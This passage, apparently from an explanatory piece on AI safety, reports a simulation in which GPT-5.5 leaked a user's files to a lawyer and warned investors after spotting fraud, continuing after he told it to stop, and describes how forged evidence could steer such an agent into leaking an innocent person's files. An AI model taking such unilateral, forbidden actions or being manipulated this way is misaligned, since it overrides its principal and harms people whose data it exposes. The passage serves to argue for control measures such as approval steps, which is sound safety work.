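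An attacker can exploit even an AI's good values. In another run of the startup-fraud simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognized that its user was defrauding investors. It passed information from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Some people would admire this, but an outsider who forged evidence of fraud might get the same agent to leak an innocent person's files. Further training in ethics could make that leak more likely unless the agent could also check the evidence. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends combining alignment with robustness, good governance and control methods, which limit the harm an AI system can do even if its developers cannot trust it. In this example, requiring approval before the agent sends files outside the company would prevent the leak even if the forgery were perfect.
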